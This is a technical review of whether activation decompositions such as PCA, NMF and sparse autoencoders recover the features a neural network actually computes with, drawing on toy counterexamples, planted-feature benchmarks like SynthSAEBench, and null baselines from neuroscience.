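If the next layer reads only the sum of two channels, a decomposition of the activations can be unique and still miss what the network computes with. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the general argument by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations capture the statistical regularities of a layer's activations, and one could look for them by finding the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables that organise the model's computation. To find them, one would draw a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another, and look for the decomposition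 that makes the graph simplest.

A faithful decomposition has to find features of the model, but the objectives of PCA, NMF and ordinary SAEs depend only on the activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warned in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that SAEs may learn more about the structure of a data set than about the network's computation.

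The Apollo researchers support their claim with four counterexamples. These are thought experiments, so they can show that decomposing one layer in isolation may go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Curves in the data

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair in its data lies on a curve, but the network has not learned this and treats x and y as unrelated. Its activations still lie on the curve, or on a transformed copy of it, so a decomposition will describe the curve. For instance, suppose y always equals x² and the network computes x + y. An SAE could learn components along directions such as (2, 4) and (3, 9), each with a clear meaning such as "x is near 2". But the network only adds its inputs, and it would add 2 and 7 the same way it adds 2 and 4.

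Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn, and many of them remain in the activations, because activations are only transformed inputs. The Apollo researchers conclude that a layer's activations could be harder to understand fully than the network itself.

Including the next layer's activations does not necessarily help. One commenter on the post imagined an MLP that only rotates the plane containing the curve. A transcoder for that MLP could still cut the curve into segments and match each segment to its rotated copy. The Apollo researchers agreed.

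In the next example, the network does use the curve but divides it differently from the SAE. The curve is one-dimensional and winds through a ten-dimensional space, and the SAE splits it into 500 short segments, one per component. The later layers might instead use 100 directions, which divide the curve more coarsely than the SAE does along most of its length and much more finely in a few places that matter to the computation.

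Token position in GPT-2 small seems to be a real example of such a curve. The Apollo researchers report that an SAE trained on the vectors entering the first layer finds components for successive stretches of it. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, so 500 equal segments would cover about two positions each. A network that depended mostly on the beginning of a text might instead give each of the first 20 positions its own direction and divide the other 1,004 among 80 more directions. A researcher couldn't tell from the shape of the curve whether the network does this.

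Work on trained SAEs suggests that choosing how finely to divide activations is a real problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted components from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some captured information the smaller SAEs had missed, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained SAEs on the component directions of other SAEs. These directions often split into further interpretable parts, so the components of the larger SAEs were not indivisible.

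Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared dictionaries for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. When the number of components rose from 16,384 to 1,048,576, the number active on more than one token in 10,000 grew by a factor of 15.6. The number whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. This could be because large dictionaries cut the activations more finely than the network needs, or because splitting a component also splits its effect, so that the pieces can fall below the threshold even if together they matter as much as before. The comparison doesn't show how finely the network itself divides the activations.

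### Colour and shape

Suppose a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four components could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", using two components for each object, or it could learn one component per object and use only one. Sparsity favours the merged components, just as the L1 penalty favoured merging "dog" and "labrador", even though colour and shape are independent and one of those earlier features never occurred without the other.

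Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains why the difference matters to later layers, using coloured shapes borrowed from Thorpe (1989). If a layer has one neuron for each combination, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. If the layer has separate neurons for colours and shapes, no weighted sum of them can do this. The weights for "black", "white", "circle" and "triangle" each appear once in the two wanted combinations and once in the two unwanted ones, so both pairs have the same total. The wanted combinations therefore cannot both be above a threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it.

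A nonlinear layer can get around this limit, and that makes the activations ambiguous. Let a layer have four coordinates b, r, s and c for blue, red, square and circle, each equal to 0 or 1. In one network, the neurons of the next layer each read one coordinate. In another, the next layer includes the neuron

ReLU(b + s − 1)

which gives 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other three objects, and it has a similar neuron for every other combination. Both networks have exactly the same activations in the first layer, so the same SAE fits both. Merged components match what the second network reads and misdescribe the first.

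SAEs do not always merge features. In reply to a comment, the Apollo researchers note that separate components are sparser when several features of each type are present at once. With three colours and three shapes present, a merged dictionary needs nine active components, one for each pairing, while a separate one needs six. Their objection is that a network need not use the sparsest description, whether merged or separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions.

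Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the colour and shape case. They trained one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models to store four features, two "colours" and two "shapes", in two dimensions. Each input had one colour and one shape. The model placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the four diagonals, which represent colour-shape combinations, under almost every learning rate and sparsity penalty. An extra penalty on components that were not at right angles did not help, because the diagonals are as perpendicular as the axes.

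Commenters objected that the experiment did not show a failure. In one version, the colour and the shape always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal and the diagonals were the natural description. Anders accepted this. One commenter also argued that the activations contain no information about the original axes, but that is too strong for the version in which the strengths varied independently. There the activations fill a square evenly, and a method that searches for statistically independent directions would recover the axes.

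The L1 penalty is slightly lower for components along the diagonals even there. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for components along the axes and (2/3)√2, or about 0.94, for components along the diagonals.

When Anders and colleagues showed a single colour or a single shape in 75% of inputs, more SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. By the same arithmetic, the average penalty is then about 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the objective favours the original features. The remaining failures probably came from training that got stuck rather than from the penalty, which Anders and colleagues suggested as the cause.

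### By-products of computing a function

In the last of the four examples, an MLP with ten hidden neurons approximates x². Each ReLU neuron has only one bend, so the network adds several together to approximate the curve. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space affects the output, the one given by the output weights. The activations also vary in other directions, as a by-product of building the curve out of straight pieces.

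We can work through this by hand with three neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) and have output weights (1, 2, 2). The output is exactly x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last column shows the output when each activation is replaced by the average activation plus its first principal component.

| x | Activation | Output | Output from the first principal component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
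| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.55 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4.64 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 8.56 |

The first principal component of these four activations is about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), and it holds 95% of the variance. The output depends only on how far the activation extends along (1, 2, 2), which is (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) at unit length and about 36 degrees from the first principal component. PCA gives the first neuron the most weight because it varies most, but the output gives it the least. Moving the activation at right angles to (1, 2, 2) doesn't change the output. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation (2, 1, 0) gives (4, 0, 0), and the output is still 4.

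The usual checks would mostly miss this. The outputs in the last column reproduce about 98% of the variance in the true outputs, even though they go negative, which a square cannot do. Steering would also seem to work, since moving the activation one unit along the principal component raises the output by 2.44, compared with 3 along the direction the network reads.

This near-success depends on what the network computes. If the output weights of the same three neurons are changed to (1, −2, 1), the network detects whether x is 1, outputting 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the other three points. The activations are unchanged, so the principal component is the same and still explains 95% of their variance. But it is now about 87 degrees from the output weight vector, and keeping only that component gives outputs of 0.43, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.02 instead of 0, 1, 0 and 0.

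An SAE trained only on the activations can do no better. With one component along each of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), it can reconstruct every activation using at most one of them. These components are easy to interpret, for example as "x is 2", but none points along (1, 2, 2) or (1, −2, 1).

Anyone can look up the output weights of such a small network, so the Apollo researchers extend the example to an MLP with 40,000 neurons. It computes 80,000 functions, each with ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, and these subspaces overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each subspace matters later in the network, but a decomposition would probably return several others. Those could look interpretable too, because each would tend to be active on inputs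 for which the subspace's function matters.

It is unknown whether by-products are this common in real networks. One commenter tentatively doubted that they dominate the SAEs trained so far, and added that several by-product components would at least be active on the right inputs.

### Replies to the argument

Studying the weights instead is not enough, because meaning has to come from data as well. One commenter replied that a person could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe if they don't know what A and B are. The weights (1, 2, 2) help to show that a network squares its input, but not whether the input is a distance or a price. This is a good reason to keep studying activations on real inputs, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) accordingly proposes decomposing activations and weights together. But the need for data does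 not resolve the four examples, because in each of them the researcher has the data and still finds the wrong components.

Another commenter argued that the differently divided curve and the merged colours and shapes are hardly failures, since the SAE has still found the right information. Adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should give the effect of "red". The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly and can be combined into any feature the model uses, and that a decomposition is supposed to find the right combinations. The commenter replied that people can at least understand "red square", unlike a list of neuron values. This is a fair defence if the aim is to learn what information a layer contains, but it doesn't help explain how the network computes with that information.

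Limited capacity also puts some pressure on a trained network to discard what it doesn't use. This reply is most relevant to the ignored curve, since variables that don't matter should tend to fade in later layers. But a network can discard a variable more easily than a relation between two variables it still needs. As long as a layer has to carry both x and y, the pairs (x, y) stay on their curve.

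The reply does not apply to the differently divided curve or to colour and shape, because there the network uses all the information. It also fails for the squaring network, which cannot drop its by-products because it needs all three neurons to square its input. Real networks don't discard everything they could, either. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues swapped the value of the largest principal component before layer 10 between inputs, at every position except the first, with almost no effect on the predictions.

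The most promising reply is that the method can work if the researcher makes a good guess about the form of the computation. A commenter argued that a researcher could notice, without looking at later layers, that the space of coloured shapes splits into two parts. A guess based on that split gives the right components for the network that reads colour and shape separately, but the wrong ones for the network with a neuron for each combination. For the curve of token positions, a researcher would have to guess which positions matter most.

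In the squaring network, a wrong guess about what the layer computes can fit the activations perfectly. A researcher who guesses that the layer squares x can look for weights that turn the four activations into 0, 1, 4 and 9. The only solution is (1, 2, 2), which is exactly the direction the output uses, and the researcher can find it without looking at the output weights. But a researcher who guesses that the layer detects x = 1 will also find an exact solution, (1, −2, 1), because every choice of target values for x = 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one. Researchers cannot tell from the activations alone which guess is right, so they have to check it against what the network does next.

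The Apollo researchers list better guesses about the forms computation takes among the possible remedies, along with methods that use gradients, several layers or the weights. They see a risk of circularity in relying on such guesses, because researchers hope to learn those forms from the decompositions. They also agreed with a commenter that their argument is not conclusive. Methods based on general assumptions such as sparsity might still find most of a network's features, with the four examples as exceptions. Alternatively, there might be many incompatible decompositions, and researchers would need information from the later layers to choose between them. The commenter suggested testing this by studying small models whose workings are fully known, one layer at a time.

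## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true variables to compare components with. Researchers have tested decompositions on simpler systems whose variables are known: a computer chip, small networks trained to output chosen variables, and artificial activations made by adding up known directions.

### A microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods, including NMF, to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers had reconstructed the chip from microscope images, and a simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. The chip's workings are well understood. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder, while small stores called registers hold the intermediate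 values.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" recorded the transistors of a simulated chip while it started up the game Space Invaders, and used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to reduce the recordings to six components. It then compared each component's coefficients over time with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose was known. One component followed the clock, which keeps the chip's operations in step, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

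The chip depends on these signals, so the NMF components matched something real. But Jonas and Kording concluded that the matches gave little insight into how the chip processes information. The clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is calculating, so knowing that it exists doesn't help explain how the chip adds two numbers or decodes an instruction.

Jonas and Kording give three reasons for the poor result. First, they simulated only the start-up of a few games, so the data left out much of what the chip can do. Second, NMF is linear, while transistors depend on one another nonlinearly. Third, the chip is hierarchical, with transistors making up logic gates and gates making up adders, whereas NMF returns a flat list of components. More varied programs would fix the first problem, but the other two also apply to PCA and largely to SAEs, which also reconstruct activations as weighted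 sums. The choice of six components probably mattered too, because NMF minimises total error and so favours signals shared by many transistors over those confined to the few transistors of one register.

Some of their other analyses show how easily the usual checks can mislead, even on a known system. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed as examples had no direct role in setting it. When they disabled transistors one at a time, losing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games they tried. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but these belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to need during start-up. A researcher who didn't know the chip might still call one a "Donkey Kong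 transistor", and it would meet two of Barez and colleagues' criteria, necessity and specificity.

The engineers who designed the 6502 had no reason to represent its variables as directions across many transistors. The failure of a low-rank decomposition on the chip is therefore only weak evidence about neural networks, which may represent many of their variables that way.

### Easy and hard features

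In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs to give two answers at once from a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The hard answer is difficult to learn because changing any one of the four inputs reverses it, so no input is informative without the other three.

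The two features were statistically independent, and the trained networks computed both correctly on inputs they had not seen. The analysis covered the last hidden layer, which is one linear step from the output. Both features have the same role there, since each determines one yes-or-no answer. If variance indicated importance, the two should account for similar amounts of it.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

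In one case, Lampinen and colleagues simplified a network by keeping only the top principal components of its activations. With two components, its answers about the easy feature stayed perfect, but its answers about the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, the easy answers failed first, and the hard ones survived the loss of more components. They also trained networks on one hard feature and up to four easy ones. With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in the third principal component, and each additional easy feature pushed it back by one, as far as the sixth. The hard feature's rank therefore depended on what else the network computed, even though its own role stayed the same.

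Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the network used the small direction. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted with and without the feature, and added or subtracted multiples of that vector. This reversed the network's answer about the feature on every input, and did not affect the other answer unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change. For a feature present half the time, the explained variance is a quarter of the squared length of its difference vector, so a tenfold gap in variance means that the hard feature's vector is about √10, or 3.2, times shorter. The output layer compensates by being more sensitive in that direction.

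Two causes seem to account for most of the gap. Networks learn easy features first, and what they learn first takes up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in more ways than a linear one. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for each input without the other. These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the relevant inputs towards the hard feature, and also trained on that feature first, the gap disappeared.

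Other properties had similar effects. Features present in 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and in transformers, features that had to be output earlier in a sequence explained more variance. But the bias does not always favour the easy feature. In image classifiers with residual connections, shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first, and adding distracting objects to the images reversed this. MLPs trained with some common optimisers and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. So researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that small components are always the complex ones.

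Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to have the same problem, because SAE training also minimises squared error and so favours features with high variance, but they did not test this. Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of variance, would not solve the problem, because most of the directions returned would be irrelevant. The network has only two outputs, so, as they point out in the follow-up, all but two dimensions of the layer are irrelevant to its behaviour.

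Researchers can only intervene on components they have already found, so intervention alone does not solve the problem. The follow-up recommends describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known components account for all of it. This would work immediately in the two-answer network, because the hard answer would remain unexplained. It is much harder in a language model, because nobody has listed its behaviours.

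There is some evidence of the same mismatch in real language models, though without a known answer to compare with. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream hold 90% of the variance after block 3. When the model ran on only its top 64 components in blocks 3 to 8, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 524. Adding the next 192 components, which hold only about 0.9% of the variance, lowered it to 145. The mismatch varies between models, however. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds that in the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, the directions with the most variance roughly coincide with those that matter most for the output.

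### Planted features

Researchers can test SAEs more directly by constructing the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying positive strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 components and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched how the activations were made. They counted a direction as recovered if some component had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This threshold is demanding, because the best match among 3,200 random directions would typically be only about 0.35.

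The four types were top-k, batch top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. JumpReLU sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary so that the first components must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. The batch top-k SAE, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to top-k's strict limit on active features, which applies to every input and leaves less room for alternative solutions.

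The test was difficult because an SAE's encoder computes each feature's value with a single linear projection, and two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size. If 20 features are present at strength 1, the activation's projection onto an absent feature's direction is a sum of 20 such overlaps, typically about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 in size. Around 1.3% of the absent features, or about 40, would then have projections above 1 by chance, which is twice the number of features present. Top-k succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three types failed because of their objectives or training.

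In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million inputs to six in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This is closer to language, where a few features are common and most are rare. All four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but top-k recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

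These percentages weight all features equally, whether a feature appears three times in a million inputs or 60,000 times. If each SAE recovered features strictly from most to least frequent, the 43% found by the top-k SAE would account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences, and the 7% to 9% found by the others would account for about 50% to 59%. The raw percentage is still the right measure for a researcher looking for something rare, such as a feature for an unusual kind of deception.

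Korznikov and colleagues think the top-k SAE's advantage is an artefact of the simple set-up, because on real activations the trained SAE did not clearly beat versions with parts frozen at random values.

### The wrong number of active components

The SAEs in that experiment had the correct sparsity. With real activations, researchers have to guess how many components should be active at once, a number known as L0. They often treat the choice as a matter of taste, since a lower L0 simplifies the description but makes the reconstruction less accurate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrong L0 also changes which components the SAE learns.

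One test used five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and the first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A batch top-k SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. A second SAE started at this correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away, and its components for the other four features each acquired some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these components acquired a negative amount of it instead.

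A smaller example shows why. Suppose feature A is present at strength 1 in a group of inputs, feature B is present at strength 1 in half of them, and the SAE may use only one component. If the component points along A, the SAE misses B half the time, and the average squared error is 0.5. If the component points along A + 0.62B, the error is about 0.28 when only A is present and 0.11 when both are, so the average falls to 0.19, but the component no longer represents either feature.

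In a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its components mixed features together, and its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE they built from the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, as is usual, would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so better optimisation cannot help. Peng and colleagues' guarantee for small dictionaries assumes the right sparsity, and this result shows why that assumption matters.

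Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many components correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. The damage from too low an L0 was also harder to undo. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this mixing as a form of feature hedging. In its original form, hedging happens when a dictionary has too few components. If A has a component but B doesn't, and the two are correlated, A's component can reduce the error by including some of B. Feature absorption is a related failure that affects hierarchies. For example, a component for "labrador" may include the "dog" direction, so that the "dog" component stays off for labradors. The reconstruction can be just as good with one fewer active component. A researcher who saw the "dog" component respond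 to poodles and terriers might reasonably label it "dog", but a monitor built on it would miss every labrador.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for mixing in real models, where the true features are unknown, by measuring how much an SAE's components overlap with one another. Components that mix in the same features overlap more, and in the 50-feature experiment the average overlap was smallest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at sparse probing, which uses a few components to predict labelled properties of a text. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

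The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. In one Gemma layer the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of higher values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend measuring it mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0. At 750, some components in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, perhaps because different features need different thresholds.

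### A larger benchmark

In most planted-feature experiments, the features are few, independent or both. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic set of artificial activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies, in which siblings never occur together. Frequencies vary widely, many features are correlated, and an average of 34 are present at once.

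They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 components each, fewer than the number of planted features, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has components. They then treated each component as a detector for the planted feature it matched best and calculated its F1 score, which combines how often the detector is right when it is active with how many of the feature's occurrences it catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best type, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method can detect those features more accurately than the SAEs did. Some of the shortfall must come from hedging, because the dictionaries were small.

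Matryoshka SAEs had the best components despite a low explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick components one at a time and subtract each from the activation before picking the next, had the highest explained variance, but their components matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other types of SAE but rose for matching pursuit SAEs, even though their components got worse. Matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve its fit. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' caution about stronger encoders, but the evidence comes from only one algorithm.

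Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on the same benchmark. In the table, "match" is the average cosine similarity between the planted features and their closest components, and k is the number of active components.

| SAE type | Explained variance, k = 20 | Match, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Match, k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
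| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Batch top-k | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Every SAE type did better with k = 100 than with k = 20, which fits the finding that too few active components do more harm than too many. But Matryoshka ranks last here and first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests. The two groups used different training settings and measured matches differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. In the table, types that fit better mostly match better too, but top-k at k = 20 and batch top-k at k = 100 have nearly the same explained variance and quite different matches. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the planted features, and rankings of SAE types from a single study deserve caution.

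### How closely planted data resemble real activations

The main argument for SynthSAEBench is that it reproduces several results already seen with language models. Matryoshka SAEs fit activations poorly but do well on other tests, matching pursuit fits them well but does poorly on those tests, and SAEs detect labelled properties less accurately than supervised classifiers. This agreement is encouraging, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included correlation and hierarchy partly because earlier work had shown that they cause trouble for SAEs.

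Many of the benchmark's settings are guesses, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how deep their hierarchies go. Each planted feature is also a single direction, so the benchmark leaves out features that form curves, such as the one for token position in GPT-2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the most important limitation is that the benchmark omits anything real networks do that nobody has thought to model.

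SynthSAEBench describes its benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold by design is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only make their test harder. That doesn't follow, because artificial data can be harder than real data in some respects. In their test, other features typically produced an accidental reading of about 0.45 of a feature's strength. The same calculation gives √(34/768), or about 0.21, for SynthSAEBench, and about 0.29 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, if 200 features are present at once. These figures assume random directions and equal strengths, but they suggest that the 100-dimensional test was unusually crowded.

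A more basic limitation is that no network uses the planted activations, so the experiments can test whether a method recovers the directions that generated the data, but not whether it is faithful to a network's computation. Lampinen and colleagues' networks do use their activations, but only in one linear step and for a handful of features.

Two kinds of test system fall between these extremes. The first is InterpBench, a set of partly artificial transformers for testing methods of finding circuits, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not consider it directly applicable to SAEs. The second is networks trained on board games. Researchers know the position at every move, so they can check whether an SAE trained on a chess model has a component for, say, a knight on F3. Such a network develops its own way of computing, which makes it more realistic than planted data, but researchers then know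 only what is on the board. The network might instead track which squares are under attack, and an SAE with components for those squares would score badly on a test that covered only pieces.

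## Comparison with chance and with repeated runs

Researchers can check a decomposition in two ways without knowing the language model's true features. They can run the same analysis where there is no learned structure, as a null baseline, and see whether the real result differs. They can also repeat the analysis with a new random seed, dictionary size or data set and see whether the same components reappear.

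### Waves from random walks

PCA most needs a null baseline when its inputs have a natural order, such as positions in a text or moments in a recording. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed PCA on a random walk, in which a point starts at the origin of a high-dimensional space and takes n steps, each in a new random direction. The path is not periodic, yet the coefficient of every leading principal component, plotted against time, is a cosine wave. The first component goes through half a cycle over the walk, the second through one cycle, and the third through one and a half.

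The derivation uses the table of dot products between the positions at every pair of times. Once we subtract the average position, the table's eigenvectors give PCA's coefficients. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two random steps are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero. The positions at times s and t share only the steps up to the earlier time, so with steps of length one, their dot product is about min(s, t), whichever directions the walk took. The table and its eigenvectors therefore depend only on time.

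The inverse of this table is simpler. Away from the two ends of the walk, it turns a list of numbers u(t) into 2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1). For a cosine, this changes only the size:

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) · cos(θt)

So cosines are the eigenvectors. In a long walk, the ones that also fit the ends have θ = πk/n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and subtracting the average position leaves them alone because each already averages to zero. For small θ, 2(1 − cos θ) is close to θ², so the original table has eigenvalues of about 1/θ², or n²/(π²k²). The variances of the components are therefore in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, component k holds a share of

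6/(π²k²)

of the total variance. That is about 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Twelve components hold about 95%, although the walk spreads over as many independent directions as it has steps. A researcher who saw these figures for a real network could easily conclude that its activations were low-dimensional.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the waves matched the formula closely. They also tracked the roughly 25 million parameters of the image classifier ResNet-50 during training. In the middle of training, the parameters' path looked almost the same as a random walk, except that the first component held more variance, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. These were parameters rather than activations, but the derivation depends only on the dot products.

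Smooth data give waves for a similar reason. Suppose the dot product between two activations depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence, and shrinks with distance. Multiplying a list of numbers by the table of these dot products replaces each number with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, which turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency. This averaging shrinks slow waves less than fast ones, so slow waves hold more variance. Without any similarity between neighbours, there are no waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull towards the origin. When the pull is so strong that each position is independent of the last, all components have equal variance apart from sampling error. The order of the rows doesn't affect PCA, so a researcher sees the waves only after plotting the coefficients in order.

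In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) called such patterns "phantom oscillations". Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to rule them out for a network trained on nuclear physics. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, they list three causes: noise, smoothness along a continuum such as time or space, and small shifts between observations. Phantom oscillations usually come as a series, with one frequency per component and the most variance at the lowest frequencies. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that dimensionality reduction optimises specific statistical features of the data, which may not agree with the explanation that seems most intuitive.

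We can see how shifts produce waves by supposing that many neurons respond to an event with the same bump of activity, f(t), but each with its own small delay δ. Then each neuron's activity is approximately

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δ · f′(t)

and two components describe all of them, one shaped like the bump and the other like its slope. The second rises and then dips below zero, which looks like a separate signal, although every neuron simply responds once. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, probably encountered this in recordings of 832 neurons from two monkeys. They used a variant of PCA that separates the effects of stimulus, decision and time. The components for the monkeys' decisions resembled one another's derivatives, and they suggest slight differences in timing between neurons as the likely cause.

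### Surrogate data

A researcher can check whether a result is an artifact by running the same analysis on the real data and on surrogate data, which share the real data's simple properties but are otherwise random. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed such a test for recordings of many neurons over time under several experimental conditions. According to Li, in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, the surrogates match the real data in the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and the correlation between neurons.

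Ordinary shuffling can't match all of these at once. According to *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, shuffling the time points keeps the dimensionality of the data but destroys their smoothness, and shuffling the conditions does the opposite. Elsayed and Cunningham's method draws surrogates from the highest-entropy distribution with the same averages and covariances as the data, to add as little other structure as possible. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* adds the constraints one at a time, with surrogates that match the covariances over time only, over time and neurons, or over time, neurons and stimuli. This shows how much simple structure is enough to reproduce a result.

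The real data pass the test if the pattern is stronger in them than in nearly all the surrogates. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies the test to rotations, in which the activity of a population of neurons circles in a plane. A search for the plane with the clearest rotation may find a rotation by chance in any sufficiently complex recording. The surrogates show how clear a rotation to expect from smoothness and correlation alone.

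A negative result can mean only that the analysis used too few neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared neural activity with 1,000 surrogates and found significant rotations, but they were no longer significant when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle and movement signals.

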